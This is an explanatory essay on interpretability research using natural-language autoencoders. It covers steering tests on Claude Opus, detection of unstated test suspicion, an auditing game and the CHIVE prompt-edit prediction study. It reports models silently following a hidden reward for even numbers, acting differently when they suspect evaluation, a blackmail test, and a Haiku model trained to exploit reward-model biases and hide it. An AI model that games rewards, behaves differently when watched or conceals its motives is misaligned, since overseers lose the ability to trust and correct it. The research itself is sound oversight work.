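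The edited text contained "mouse" and "house", so the steering may have worked simply because the added vector made those words more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Steering at other positions would help to test this, because a general push toward "mouse" should work in many places, while a plan should matter mostly where the model makes it. Lindsey and colleagues ran this check with their own features on the older Haiku model and found an effect only at the line break. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. These results support the claim that Haiku plans its rhymes, which makes the NLA's account more believable, but they don't test the NLA's vector in Opus.

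### From reward to penalty

The second case avoids the problem with "mouse". The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Without that line, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the last character of the line of code, averaged the difference over five sampled explanations, and added it at that character. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. This made odd numbers more common than adding a random vector did, and Opus always answered with a number.

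The researchers conclude that the explanation captured a belief Opus formed about the situation before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state would then be causally connected to the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward some kind of output.

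Another, simpler possibility is that a vector for "penalty" may make Opus more cautious, and therefore more likely to do what the user asked. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by rewarding odd numbers and asking for an odd number. The steered model should switch to even numbers if the vector represents "odd numbers are penalized", but keep giving odd ones if the vector only makes the model more obedient.

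The behaviour is also fragile. The share of even answers changed with the size of the reward, small details of the prompt, and rounding in the computation. The researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

Vitenko's experiments show that an edit to an explanation doesn't always do what its words suggest. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to doubt itself, Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of the explanation, which predicts what comes next, with a prediction that the derivation would continue. Vitenko then used the average difference as a single steering direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks shortened answers to school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Subtracting it made the model doubt itself more, but a direction built from an edit that predicted "Wait, let me double-check that" did not add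 doubt.

Nor did Vitenko test whether the verbalizer's explanations were necessary. Hand-written sentences might have produced an equally good direction.

### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, so Anthropic wants to detect suspicions that a model doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader look for signs of this suspicion in the explanations. They flagged a response if even one token was positive. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. This confirms that it read the explanations correctly, but not that they were accurate, since nobody can observe what Opus believed.

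They therefore changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measurement moved with it:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | More than 5% of responses flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned a test |
| Adding or subtracting a "this is a test" direction | Flags rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
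| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Flags fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

Anthropic reports rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour in coding, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of its chatbot.

The comparison with ordinary use matters because the rule is sensitive to false alarms. If each explanation independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a false sign of suspicion, about 4.9% of responses would have at least one among their 50 tokens. Because the rate in the chatbot data is low, random false alarms are unlikely to explain a rate of 26%.

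Šekrst and Geld object that the state may only encode artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark, since such a state would respond to all three changes in the same way. Some details fit their reading. The measure flagged two of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations, so the subject alone may be enough to trigger it. Some explanations also named the benchmark's format without mentioning suspicion.

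The steering result is the weakest of the three. The researchers added the "this is a test" direction at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may only have reported what they had added. The result is good evidence that the verbalizer can recognize the direction, but weak evidence about what Opus believes without steering.

The measure also misses cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus stated suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, and explanations of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

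A more informative prompt would look like a test without giving Opus reason to believe it is being tested, or the reverse. For example, a student could paste in a real exam question, or a test could imitate a casual chat but include a clear clue that it is staged. If the flags follow the clue rather than the exam format, the word "belief" is easier to defend. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the belief affected what Opus did.

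### Finding a hidden motive

The explanations may help people find out things about a model, whatever they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in an auditing game with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned of 52 supposed biases of reward models. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models supposedly give such recipes higher scores.

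The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use various tools. It won if its report established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not if it only listed odd behaviours. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found a reference to known biases of reward models.

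This result is encouraging as a test of usefulness, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Information about the biases may already have been in the verbalizer's starting weights, but that matters less for auditing than for testing faithfulness, because those weights came from the model under audit. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, but mostly supplied the concept connecting those behaviours. They didn't help when the auditor could search only the pretraining data, because that data included the documents about the biases and a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately. NLAs did raise the auditor's success rate when it could also search the data from later training. In that setting, it searched mainly the later data, apparently because it expected to find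 the cause there.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In the auditing game, researchers planted the answer, whereas *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) looks for behaviour that nobody planted. Its method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model on prompts mostly from real conversations, picks out surprising responses and edits the prompts to find the cause.

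In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

They turned such experiments into predictions for another model to judge. A predictor reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will substantially change the behaviour. In the true cases, the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. In the false ones, it had changed it by at most 15. The predictor could also consult one interpretability tool up to five times, reading as many as 32 positions each time with an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 predictions about Gemma:

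| Information for the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. Allowing more consultations or more positions made no difference, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

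The explanations did affect the predictions. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, and more than four fifths of these changes were toward "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

In one failure, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's explanations were about listing famous streamers. They described the subject reasonably, since xQc is one, but they led the predictor to conclude wrongly that the default didn't matter.

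Karvonen and colleagues then searched the NLA's output for direct statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. They found one in only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 cases where the edited part was the cause. Reading every token instead of the ones the predictor chose raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared in 47% of the cases where the edited part was the cause and 30% of those where it wasn't. But adding these clues to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

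### Why one test succeeds and the other fails

In the auditing game, the auditor isn't told which concept matters. Neither the recipe nor the request for it mentions reward models, so a single reference to them in an explanation is conspicuous and nearly reveals the answer. Looking for such out-of-place references also works for models with a secret word, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the word from most of their fine-tuned models. In CHIVE, the proposed edit gives the predictor the concept but not its connection to the behaviour.

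The two results are therefore compatible, and they fit Šekrst and Geld's distinction rather well. An NLA can help by identifying what an activation contains, even if it doesn't describe what the activation does. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training improved the detection of secret words but not of whether a hint had caused an error.

CHIVE doesn't show that the activations lack causal information. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the information may be there but current tools fail to extract it, or that finding it may require the model's weights. A single vector may also be too little to reveal a cause, because a cause connects an earlier part of the prompt to a later part of the response. Some of the edits may be impossible to predict without running them, so the best possible score is unknown. The NLAs tested were for Gemma and Qwen, and Claude's might do better.

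A defender could object that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. In response, Karvonen and colleagues took four of the strange behaviours from the case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such as replying in Russian to an English prompt. They described these behaviours to two older Claude models whose training had ended before the NLA paper appeared. For every behaviour, both models had the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a model can list the right cause without an NLA, choosing it from the list is the harder task.

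Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor steer the model, because steering is too close to running the edit. Without that rule, their collection could provide the large-scale intervention test that NLAs still need. For the function with the misleading names, a tester would find an explanation that mentions a range from "min" to "max", change it to describe two neutral names, and steer Gemma with the difference. If the explanation describes what the state does, the error should become much rarer, as it did when the researchers renamed the inputs.
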